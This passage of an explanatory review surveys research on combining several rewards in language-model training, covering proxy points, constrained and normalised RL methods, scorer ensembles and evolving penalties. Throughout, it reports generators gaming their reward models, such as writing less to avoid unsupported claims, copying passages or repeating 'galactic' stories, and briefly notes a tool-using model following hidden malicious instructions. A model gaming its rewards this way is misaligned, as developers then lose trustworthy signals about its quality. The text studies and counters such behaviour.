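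Criteria can also have different proxy points, the values of their component rewards beyond which raising them makes the text worse. If the proxy point were 0.8 for relevance and 0.6 for creativity, a fixed sum would still reward increases in both up to 1.0, and any single stopping point would be unlikely to suit both.

### Measuring proxy points singly and together

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe their work as the first study of over-optimisation with a composite reward. They used GPT-2, already an old model by then, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations between people. The model read a few turns and wrote the next one.

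Both component rewards compared the model's reply with the real one. The first, METEOR, measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second uses a classifier that sorts replies by intent, such as informing or asking a question, and gives one point if the two intents match. Both rewards come closest to measuring relevance, one of the five criteria for creative text.

The gold reward was an average of six automatic measures not used in training. Three measured overlap with the real reply, and three measured the variety and length of the output. No person rated the replies. The researchers looked for a measure that would rise and then fall as either reward was optimised, because they wanted to study over-optimisation, not to model human taste. The experiment can therefore show how to handle proxy points where they exist, but not how common they are or which replies people would prefer.

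To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained the model with PPO on one reward at a time, either METEOR or intent, without a KL penalty. For each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they took the reward value at the peak as its proxy point. They then pooled the measurements from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at about 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the two peaks they had found separately.

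The researchers attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. Training on METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so the position of the METEOR peak depends on the intent score at the time. An invented formula shows how peaks found separately can mislead. Suppose quality is $2x+2y-x^2-y^2-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two rewards and the last term reflects an overlap between them. If either reward stays at 0, quality peaks when the other reaches 1. But raising both to 1 gives a quality of 1, no better than raising only one. Quality is highest, at 1.33, when both rewards are two-thirds.

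### Turning rewards into targets

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as targets. In their most successful method, the generator tries to stay as close as possible to the reference model while its average rewards match the targets:

$$\max_{\pi}\ -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_k(\pi)=\theta_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $v_k$ is the generator's average score on criterion $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the proxy point. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which reward is the goal and drift is the cost. To solve the problem, the researchers gave each constraint a weight $\xi_k$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and combined everything into one expression:

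$$L(\pi,\xi)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_k \xi_k\,\big(v_k(\pi)-\theta_k\big)$$

Training updates the generator to increase $L$ and the weights to decrease it. With a step size of $\eta$, each weight changes by $\eta(\theta_k-v_k)$. If METEOR averages 0.20 and its target is 0.23, its weight rises and training pushes the score up. If METEOR overshoots to 0.25, the weight falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the score down. The developer sets the targets but no longer has to choose the weights.

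The researchers compared this method, ξ-PPO, with four others.

| Method | What training aims for | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A high weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Scores close to the proxy points, with fixed weights | Targets |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Minimum scores |
| All-PPO | A high weighted sum, with a limit on KL | Maximum scores |
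| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exact targets |

For the two methods with fixed weights, the researchers picked the best setting from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. In μ-PPO a weight cannot fall below zero, so nothing pulls a score back once it has passed its minimum. The intent score drifted past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference. All-PPO did worse than both. It maximises the same scores that its constraints hold down, and its weights swung back and forth during training.

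Further runs supported the choice of targets. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Targets 10% higher pushed the rewards beyond the point where they were useful. The joint proxy points also worked better than the separate ones. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO with fixed weights. However, one ξ-PPO run lost control of METEOR after about twice the normal training time, and its evaluation score dropped.

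The sample replies suggest the practical gains were modest. In one conversation, a patient complained of a sore throat and a headache. PPO replied that the other person was always busy, while ξ-PPO asked about a fever and then answered its own question. The replies scored 0.64 and 0.70 respectively in the evaluation, but neither sounds natural.

The method also needs at least occasional access to the gold reward. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to make it less demanding with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, using periodic checks of the evaluation score. This worked well with two rewards. With three, it beat fixed weights while using a third of the training steps. However, the third reward was BLEU, which was already one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so that test is less independent. With five criteria, the search would have to cover many more combinations,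 and for creative writing each check would probably require human readers.

Proxy points would help with the invented poems about the winter sea. Capping the consistency and form scores at 0.9 lowers the repeated line's total from 3.95 to 3.8 and leaves the cliché's at 3.9, so the cliché ranks first. But Moskovitz and colleagues constrain averages over many outputs, not individual texts. A generator can average 0.6 on consistency by writing poems that all score 0.6, or by writing six perfect poems and four incoherent ones.

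### Constraints after GPT-2

Xu and colleagues at Meta avoided this problem with averages in *The Perfect Blend* (2024), which applied constraints to the training of a general chat model. Different kinds of task had their own reward models and judges. The judges, some rule-based and some language models, checked whether each answer broke a requirement, and a high reward could not make up for a failed check. Xu and colleagues reported that models trained with ordinary PPO severely exploited their rewards on coding tasks and that their own method prevented this.

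Learned weights can also make training unstable, as they did in All-PPO. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why. The usual updates guarantee only that the average of all the versions produced during training approaches the solution, whereas developers normally release the last version. Their simplest example can be reduced to two numbers, $x$ and $y$, with one update trying to raise the product $xy$ and the other trying to lower it:

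$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha x_t$$

The solution is at zero, but the numbers circle it and move further away. Each step multiplies their squared distance from zero by $1+\alpha^2$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as at the start.

Li and colleagues' method predicts the next change in both the generator and the weights, then uses the prediction to correct the actual update. They prove that the last version converges to the best solution if training can choose any distribution over texts. For a real network, they prove that the last version gets close to the best solution, and that the remaining gap depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes that some generator satisfies every constraint by some margin. If a developer sets five demanding thresholds for a poem generator, there may be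 no such generator.

### When different scores produce the same update

GRPO introduces another problem because it divides the combined rewards by their spread within each group. Suppose there are two criteria, each scored 0 or 1, and the generator writes two texts for each prompt. For one prompt, the first text fails both criteria and the second passes one, so their totals are 0 and 1. For another, the first text fails both and the second passes both, so their totals are 0 and 2.

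In the first group, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by one less than the number of texts), so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. In the second group, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. A text that passes both criteria therefore gets an update only as strong as a text that passes one.

*GDPO* (January 2026) distinguishes the two cases by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In the first group, one reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71, and the other contributes nothing because both texts failed it. In the second group, both rewards contribute, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. A final step rescales the advantages over the batch of prompts so they do not grow as the developer adds more rewards.

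Separate normalisation does not recover all the lost information. *GDPO* gives an example with three texts, in which the first two pass only the first criterion and the third passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO makes no update. Normalising each reward separately produces non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they are exact opposites and cancel when added, so the update is still zero even though the texts have different strengths.

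In the first of three test tasks, small models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that would distinguish the two groups in the example above, but the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0%.

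The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. A different 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 29.8% of problems from the AIME competition but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. After GRPO, it solved 23.1% and exceeded the limit 10.8% of the time. With separate normalisation, it solved 29.4% and exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time. Separate normalisation thus shortened the answers while leaving accuracy on this benchmark almost unchanged.

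The third task rewarded code for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. On problems from one programming contest, programs from both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but separate normalisation reduced the share of programs with errors from 3.9% to 2.5%.

### Why changing the weights may have little effect

The mathematics experiments also show how hard it can be to control training through weights. Both methods brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Short answers were so much easier to learn than correct ones that moderate changes in weight made little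 difference.

Changing the length reward itself worked better. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, the model trained with separate normalisation solved 57.7% of AIME problems, up from 53.1% and above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Once the length reward depended on correctness, reducing its weight also had the gradual effect the researchers had expected.

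A developer could apply the same approach to creative text by counting a high score for writing only if the text follows the rules on form. The advertising slogan that broke its client's rules but scored 9.0 for writing would then receive no reward. The check on form would need to be reliable, because one mistake would also remove the reward for good writing.

Separate normalisation also has a drawback for creative text, as the invented poems show. The vivid poem scored far above the other two on creativity and only slightly below them on relevance. This method divides each gap by the spread of scores on that criterion, so the small deficit in relevance counts as much as the large lead in creativity. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are about +1.3 for the cliché, −4.0 for the vivid poem and +2.7 for the repeated line. The vivid poem would need a creativity weight of about 4.0 to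 come first, compared with 1.3 when the scores are added before normalisation. Equalising the scales discards the size of the differences, which may be what matters most when one text is exceptional.

### Reducing the weight of criteria already mastered

Separate normalisation can also give too much weight to rare failures on a criterion that the generator already meets almost every time. Suppose 16 texts are each marked pass or fail on form and on consistency, and 15 pass on form while 8 pass on consistency. The one text that fails on form gets a normalised form score of −3.9, while a consistent text gets only +1.0 for consistency. If the text that fails on form is consistent, its advantage is therefore −2.9, and training makes it much less likely, even though the generator already gets the form right 94% of the time and still needs to learn consistency.

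*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, from August 2026, reduces the weight of each reward as its average approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the average reward across the batch, as a share of the possible range, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method discounts mastered criteria. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, the weight on form in the example falls to 0.125 and the weight on consistency to 0.59. The poem's advantage becomes +0.11, so training now makes the poem slightly more likely.

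In the clearest test, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained to answer mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 49.9% with this method and 42.6% with separate normalisation alone, but its answers were longer, at 856 tokens compared with 487. Another adaptive method, SAW, reached 47.4% with answers of almost the same length. The lead over SAW is uncertain because each method had only two or three training runs and results varied by about two points between runs. Before this training, the model scored 47.8% with answers averaging 2,212 tokens.

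The other results show a similar trade-off between criteria. In 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run per setting, the method was more accurate than separate normalisation alone in 12 but produced more overlong answers in 10. On code, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but its programs also had more errors on two of those three. The method does not require the generator to maintain a score it has already achieved.

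That could increase toxicity. Suppose 98% of a generator's poems are non-toxic and its average creativity score is 0.4. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, the weight on non-toxicity falls to 0.05, while creativity keeps a weight of 0.68. If one poem in a group of 16 is toxic but also one standard deviation more creative than the average, it loses about 0.2 for toxicity and gains 0.7 for creativity, so training would make that poem more likely. It is better to treat non-toxicity as a minimum that the generator must keep meeting, as μ-PPO does with its rewards.

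The method also assumes that an unmastered reward can still improve. If a creativity scorer never gives any poem more than 0.6, however good the poem is, the method will treat creativity as unmastered and keep its weight high indefinitely.

### Adjusting for rewards that overlap

Scorers often overlap, and a developer who adds a second scorer for much the same quality may give that quality more influence than intended. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines how GRPO responds to this overlap. Rewards that rise and fall together widen the spread of the total, and a wider spread makes GRPO's updates smaller for a given difference in total reward. But a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the spread and hide the agreement between the others.

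Their method, published in September 2026, divides by a quantity that depends only on the correlations:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k\big(r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_m \rho_{km}}}$$

Here $\rho_{km}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $m$ within the group. For five copies of the same reward, the denominator is 5, so the duplication does not change the size of the update.

Hu and colleagues tested this on models with up to eight billion parameters. For code they combined seven rewards, several of which depended on each other, since a program cannot pass its tests unless it runs. A seven-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% under GRPO and 48.9% with separate normalisation. But on one benchmark 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% under GRPO. When the correlation adjustment was added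 to separate normalisation, the average fell slightly to 48.2%.

They also trained models to use software tools while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output, a task in which usefulness and security can conflict. For a three-billion-parameter model, a combined measure of the two rose from 60.1% under GRPO to 89.6%. Almost all the improvement came from usefulness, because the GRPO model had already resisted every attack in that test, while the new one followed the malicious instructions in 1.5% of cases.

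The correlation adjustment changes how much each group of texts affects training, but not the order or relative size of the advantages within a group. The repeated line about the winter sea would still rank first, but its advantage would be only +0.03 instead of the +0.9 it gets under GRPO, because the method no longer turns a small difference in total score into a large update. Duplicate scorers also keep their extra influence. If the scorers for relevance and consistency both mainly reward safe phrasing, safe phrasing still counts twice and creativity once.

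### What better weighting cannot repair

If fixed sums were the main cause, other ways of combining the rewards should give clearly better results. Williams (2024) tested this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF). He trained separate scorers for principles such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy, then tried several functions for combining their scores into the reward for PPO. Training on separate scorers worked better than training on a single overall one, but the choice of combining function made little difference.

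This counts against the strongest version of the view, but it doesn't refute the later results. A sum and a product both favour a text that scores higher than another on every principle, so they can rank two texts differently only when each scores higher on some principle. In the mathematics experiments, shorter answers were often less accurate, so the two rewards conflicted, and the method of combining them mattered a good deal. Creativity and consistency may conflict in the same way, but none of these studies trained a generator on both.

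A more serious limitation is that no weighting method can detect whether a scorer is right. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* includes a test in which the length reward was wrongly set to zero for about 30% of answers. Correctness fell by 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points under every method tested, compared with gains of 9.9 to 11.7 points from training with accurate rewards. The drop was smallest with saturation-aware reweighting and was 5.9 points with separate normalisation, though each figure comes from a single run. When the length reward was wrong for only 10% of answers, correctness hardly changed.

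These errors were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Over-optimisation usually involves consistent errors, which are worse because training can exploit them. They can also mislead the adaptive methods. A scorer that wrongly gives low marks to good texts appears to measure something the generator has not yet learned, so saturation-aware reweighting gives it more influence. Hu and colleagues state that their method does not correct biased or badly specified rewards.

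The invented poems show why weighting alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the creativity scorer rates repetition as if it were a bold stylistic choice and gives the repeated line 0.3 instead of 0.1. The repeated line now scores at least as high as the cliché on all five criteria. No set of positive weights can rank the cliché first, and neither can multiplying the scores, capping them or judging each poem by its lowest score. A method like ξ-PPO could rank it first by penalising scores above their targets, but the developer would first have to learn from readers that a consistency score of 0.95 was too high. With that information, the developer could also correct the consistency scorer directly.

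## The view that the fault lies in the individual reward signals

The repeated line about the winter sea comes first mainly because the consistency scorer gives it 0.95. If a better scorer gave it 0.3, its total with equal weights would fall from 3.95 to 3.3 and it would come last, without any change to the weights or the KL penalty. Some researchers think many apparent conflicts between criteria arise this way, because a scorer measures one of the qualities badly or too coarsely, or has become unreliable as the generator's writing changed. On this view, the remedy is to improve the scorers.

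### Scoring sentences instead of whole texts

One way to improve a reward signal is to give it more often. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested this on toxicity alone. They used GPT-2 large, already an old model, and prompts from a collection of 100,000 web sentences that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

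In one version, the generator received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the sentence before:

$$r_j=T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $T$ is the classifier's score and $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. Suppose a text's toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6, while the whole-text reward is 0.4. If an empty text has a toxicity of 0, the sum of the sentence rewards is always 1 less than the whole-text reward, so both versions rank finished texts in the same order. The sentence rewards only add information about where the toxicity arose.

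That information made the text much less toxic than the single reward did, with less loss of fluency. The researchers scored the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged those scores over prompts. The untuned model scored 0.192, the model with the single reward 0.130 and the model with sentence rewards 0.081. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and treated lower values as a sign of fluency. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. The variety of word sequences hardly changed.

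Most of the apparent loss of fluency therefore came from an imprecise reward signal rather than a real conflict between fluency and low toxicity. This is good evidence for the view, but the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score, so the experiment shows that sentence rewards optimise a proxy more efficiently, not that people found the text less offensive. The experiment also tested only continuations of up to 48 tokens.

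Scoring each line of a poem separately could discourage a slur in one line without discouraging a superb image in another. This works for toxicity because a single line can be toxic, but it is harder to say which line makes a whole poem original.

### Separate rewards that compete

In Wu and colleagues' second task, a T5 model, an older kind of text generator, answered factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the exact words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and those that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information. The researchers used these annotations to train three scorers. The relevance scorer rated each part of a sentence, the factuality scorer each sentence, and the completeness scorer the whole answer. For comparison, they trained a single scorer on the same annotators' overall preferences between answers. Each kind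 of annotation took about six minutes per question.

The narrower scorers seem to have been easier to train. The completeness scorer picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall scorer. The generator trained on three rewards also made fewer errors of every kind than the one trained on overall preference, which produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model. But when annotators compared 200 pairs of whole answers, they preferred the three-reward generator in 61 pairs and the overall-preference generator in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

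Better signals did not stop the criteria from competing. The researchers kept the weights on factuality and completeness fixed and changed only the weight on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score | Length compared with the middle setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 100% |
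| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 111% |

With a high weight on relevance, the model answered briefly and left out background from the passages. With a low weight, it used more of the passages, which made its answers more complete and accurate but less focused. These ratings come from the training scorers, but the researchers also read 30 sets of answers and found the same pattern in 24.

Removing a scorer altogether had a stronger effect. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages, and the share of text rated relevant fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Each scorer had been limiting an exploit that another encouraged.

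Some of the conflict between relevance and completeness may come from measurement error. The relevance scorer was right only 69.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes and found that all of them concerned background information. In some, the scorer marked useful background as irrelevant, and training on that mistake would shorten an answer that people considered fine. In others, it marked irrelevant background as relevant. A more accurate scorer would probably reduce the conflict, though longer answers usually do contain more irrelevant material along with more of what the reader needs.

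### When nothing rewards what is missing

A scorer can be accurate and still make the text worse if no other scorer measures what the generator gives up. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) showed this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wanted long answers without invented claims. Their first reward was 1 if a judge found every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise.

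A hypothetical example shows why this shortens answers. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a 16-sentence answer earns the reward 44% of the time, an 8-sentence answer 66% and a 4-sentence answer 81%. The easiest way for the model to increase its reward is therefore to write less. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

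They then also rewarded coverage. For each question, two language models wrote checklists of what a good answer should include, and a third merged them into one rubric with required and optional points. An answer earned 0.8 for covering all the required points, and only then could it earn the remaining 0.2 from optional points. A third reward component gave credit when a judge preferred the answer overall to one from the untrained model. The results for Qwen3-4B follow.

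| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and overall preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

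Training on the reward for support alone almost doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less. Weighting support and coverage at one half each changes the incentive. If a question has ten required points and each new sentence covers one of them, a sentence adds 0.04 to the reward for coverage. If it has a 95% chance of being supported, it lowers the expected reward for support by at most 0.025, so adding it raises the expected total reward.

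The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed competitor's, although the training was not designed to teach creative writing. Rewarding the model only for supported claims halved that share. The full combination was the only reward that improved both support and creative writing in both models. The gains in the Llama model's creative writing were tiny, however, and the paper's text and table disagree on some of its figures.

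Wang and colleagues also report that an all-or-nothing combination, in which one unsupported sentence cancels the credit for coverage, had the same weaknesses as rewarding support alone. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, a length reward worked better when it depended on a correct answer. The results probably differ because a mathematics problem has only one final answer to get right, while a long text can fail in any sentence. Taking away all of a story's credit for one weak line would likewise encourage the generator to write less.

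Coverage made the trade-off less severe and stopped the model from earning a high reward by leaving things out, but it did not remove the conflict. With the full combination, 27.3% of answers were fully supported, well below the 41.2% achieved with the support reward alone.

### Whether more accurate scorers train better generators

If poor measurement is the main problem, more accurate scorers should produce better generators. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, using questions and annotations collected by Wu and colleagues. They trained scorers for relevance, factuality and completeness and saved versions at many points, from almost untrained to fully trained. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these scorers to train T5 generators of three sizes with PPO, and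 stopped a run if the generator drifted too far from the reference model.

Scorers of moderate accuracy produced the best generators on all three criteria and at all three sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that generators overfit to the most accurate scorers. They found no single pattern in the rewards the scorers gave. Compared with the most accurate scorer, the one that trained the best generator gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

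The finding is weaker than it sounds, because other reward models evaluated the generators. Those models were trained for the same dataset, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were about the same as those of the best scorers under test. A model that is wrong about relevance three times in ten is a poor gold reward. The comparison also favours the middle of the accuracy range by chance. If 20 scorers all trained equally good generators and only random variation separated the results, the most accurate scorer would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first.

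It seems sound to conclude, more narrowly, that a scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how well it will train a generator, because the examples predate training and over-optimisation happens on texts the generator writes later.

### Several scorers for one criterion

Another remedy is to train several scorers for the same quality and compare them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preferences. The models differed only in their random starting values and in the order of the training data. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: by taking the average, by taking the lowest, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

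$$R=\frac1n\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\text{var}(R_1,\dots,R_n)$$

Averaging five consistency scores is different from adding the rewards for five criteria. The consistency scorers all estimate the same thing, so if they differ, at least one is wrong, and averaging their scores cancels errors. A creativity score of 0.9 and a non-toxicity score of 0.5 can both be right, and adding them sets the rate at which one quality can be traded for the other. A penalty for disagreement therefore makes sense among scorers of one quality, but among different criteria it would punish uneven texts, such as the vivid poem.

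Averaging cancels only the errors that the scorers do not share. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error to 45% of its original size. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 71%. If all five consistency scorers check only for contradictions, they will all give the repeated line a high score, and it will still rank first whether the scores are combined using the average, the minimum or a penalty for disagreement.

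Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator against much smaller reward models, with a seven-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its scorers did not lead to over-optimisation, even when choosing the best of 12,500 texts. Using the plain average did when the preferences were noisy, because one scorer that greatly overrates a text can still raise the average.

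With PPO, the two cautious methods worked best when combined with a small KL penalty. They reduced over-optimisation without one, but a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

Later work is less optimistic. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model and found that ensembles failed to prevent several real exploits. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust when their members are pre-trained separately, but all members still share some failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator to solve school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several language models as the reward. The combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but late in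 training it still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

### Renewing the scorers

If an ensemble is trained before reinforcement learning begins, its training data includes none of the texts that the generator writes later. In iterated training, developers collect new preferences on the generator's latest texts, retrain the scorer and train the generator again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of doing this over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter generator and a much larger gold model in place of human annotators.

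The simplest and most effective method was to train each new scorer on all the preferences collected so far and restart the generator from its original version. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the generator was about 200 nats from its starting point, but in later rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting mattered because a generator that had learned to exploit an early scorer often failed to recover when training continued with a better one.

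With 70-million-parameter scorers, neither averaging the old and new scorers' scores nor averaging their parameters did significantly better than using the latest scorer alone. Coste and colleagues got different results, but their five scorers all had the same training data. The scorers here came from successive rounds, and the older ones had never been trained on the generator's recent texts. Averaging gives these outdated scorers as much weight as the latest one. It helped more with 160-million-parameter scorers, and by the fourth round it did almost as well as pooling all the data. Wolf and colleagues still considered pooling the data and restarting the generator the most reliable method.

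### Adding penalties as new exploits appear

Retraining a scorer takes time, and the generator can find a new exploit within a few dozen steps. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published a method in October 2026 that responds during training. The method, Dynalize, keeps the original reward model and subtracts penalties from its score:

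$$R_{\text{train}}=R_{\text{model}}-\lambda m$$

Here $R_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score for a text, and $m$ is the number of faults from the current list that a judge model finds in it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a text with three listed faults loses 1.5 points.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent texts with their scores and looks for faults in the texts that training is about to reinforce. If it finds the same fault in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description of the fault that a smaller judge model can check on a single text. A second check discards the description if the list of penalties already covers that fault. The judge then applies the whole list to every new text, and a penalty is removed once none of the texts trigger it.

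The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and short stories. For the stories, they used about 12,400 prompts and a reward model trained on people's choices between stories. A separate language model scored the results from 0 to 100 on a creative-writing benchmark. With the reward model alone, the score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, although the reward kept rising. With the penalties, the score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, so stopping the first run at its peak would still have left it below the second run's final score.

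Without penalties, the stories became more alike. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's private reasoning changed too, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The penalties for stories show how many criteria one reward model can fail on. An early one targeted dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and another targeted fragments of garbled text. Later ones penalised stories that raised the stakes to a cosmic scale, repeated a line of the prompt as a refrain, changed a character's name partway through or had a sceptic abandon his position after one short speech. Several of these are failures of consistency or relevance in stories that a reward for general quality had favoured.

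Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could repair the reward model. In the counselling task, they collected about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the faults on the list and the other had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and retrained the model. The new model was 78.6% accurate on test data, compared with 78.5% for the old one. The generator exploited it too, but mostly in different ways. This is strong evidence that developers can't rely on fixing a reward model once.

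The evidence that the stories improved is weaker, because no people rated them. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, and it may have scored the stories higher only because they lacked the faults it had listed. The researchers confirmed the improvement in counselling with two other judge models, but they report no such check for the stories. Developers can also apply the method only after an exploit has appeared, and each penalty adds a term to the composite reward whose weight they have to choose.

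### What perfect scorers would leave unresolved

If each of the five criteria had a scorer that always agreed with careful readers, some conflicts would disappear. The vivid poem about the winter sea scores only 0.5 for non-toxicity because it contains one harsh word. If that word is a drowning sailor's curse that offends nobody in context, a perfect scorer might give the poem 0.9. Its total would then rise from 3.7 to 4.1, beating the cliché's 3.9 without any change in the weights.

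If the word does offend readers, the score of 0.5 is correct and the conflict is real. With the repeated line now in last place, the cliché beats the vivid poem until the weight on creativity exceeds about 1.3. No scorer can determine whether that weight is right, because that depends on how much offence a reader would accept for a better image. The same is true of the balance between relevance and completeness in long answers. Perfect scorers would measure exactly how much focus an answer loses when it includes more background, but somebody would still have to decide how much to include.

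Perfect scores for individual texts would also miss faults that appear only across many texts. A story set in a galactic empire may be original, but not if the same generator has written a thousand like it. A scorer that scores one story at a time could rate each correctly and still train the generator to write the same story for everyone. Preventing this requires a different signal that compares texts with each other, rather than a more accurate version of the old one.

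Careful readers do not always agree either. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which better annotation can reduce, but some comes from differences in taste. A scorer that perfectly predicted the average reader's view of creativity would still be wrong about some readers, because one may like strict sonnets while another finds them dull.

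## The view that one generator cannot serve every criterion

When readers' tastes differ, a generator trained on their average preference may please none of them. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, argue that no single model can match everyone's preferences. A developer who fixes the weights before training makes the trade-offs for users, who cannot easily see how they were made. Rame and colleagues prefer to produce a range of generators, compare the results and then choose among them. Other researchers want one generator with an adjustable balance. Under either approach, a children's publisher and a horror magazine can each use a different weight for creativity, so the developer does not have to find a single right one.

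### The Pareto front

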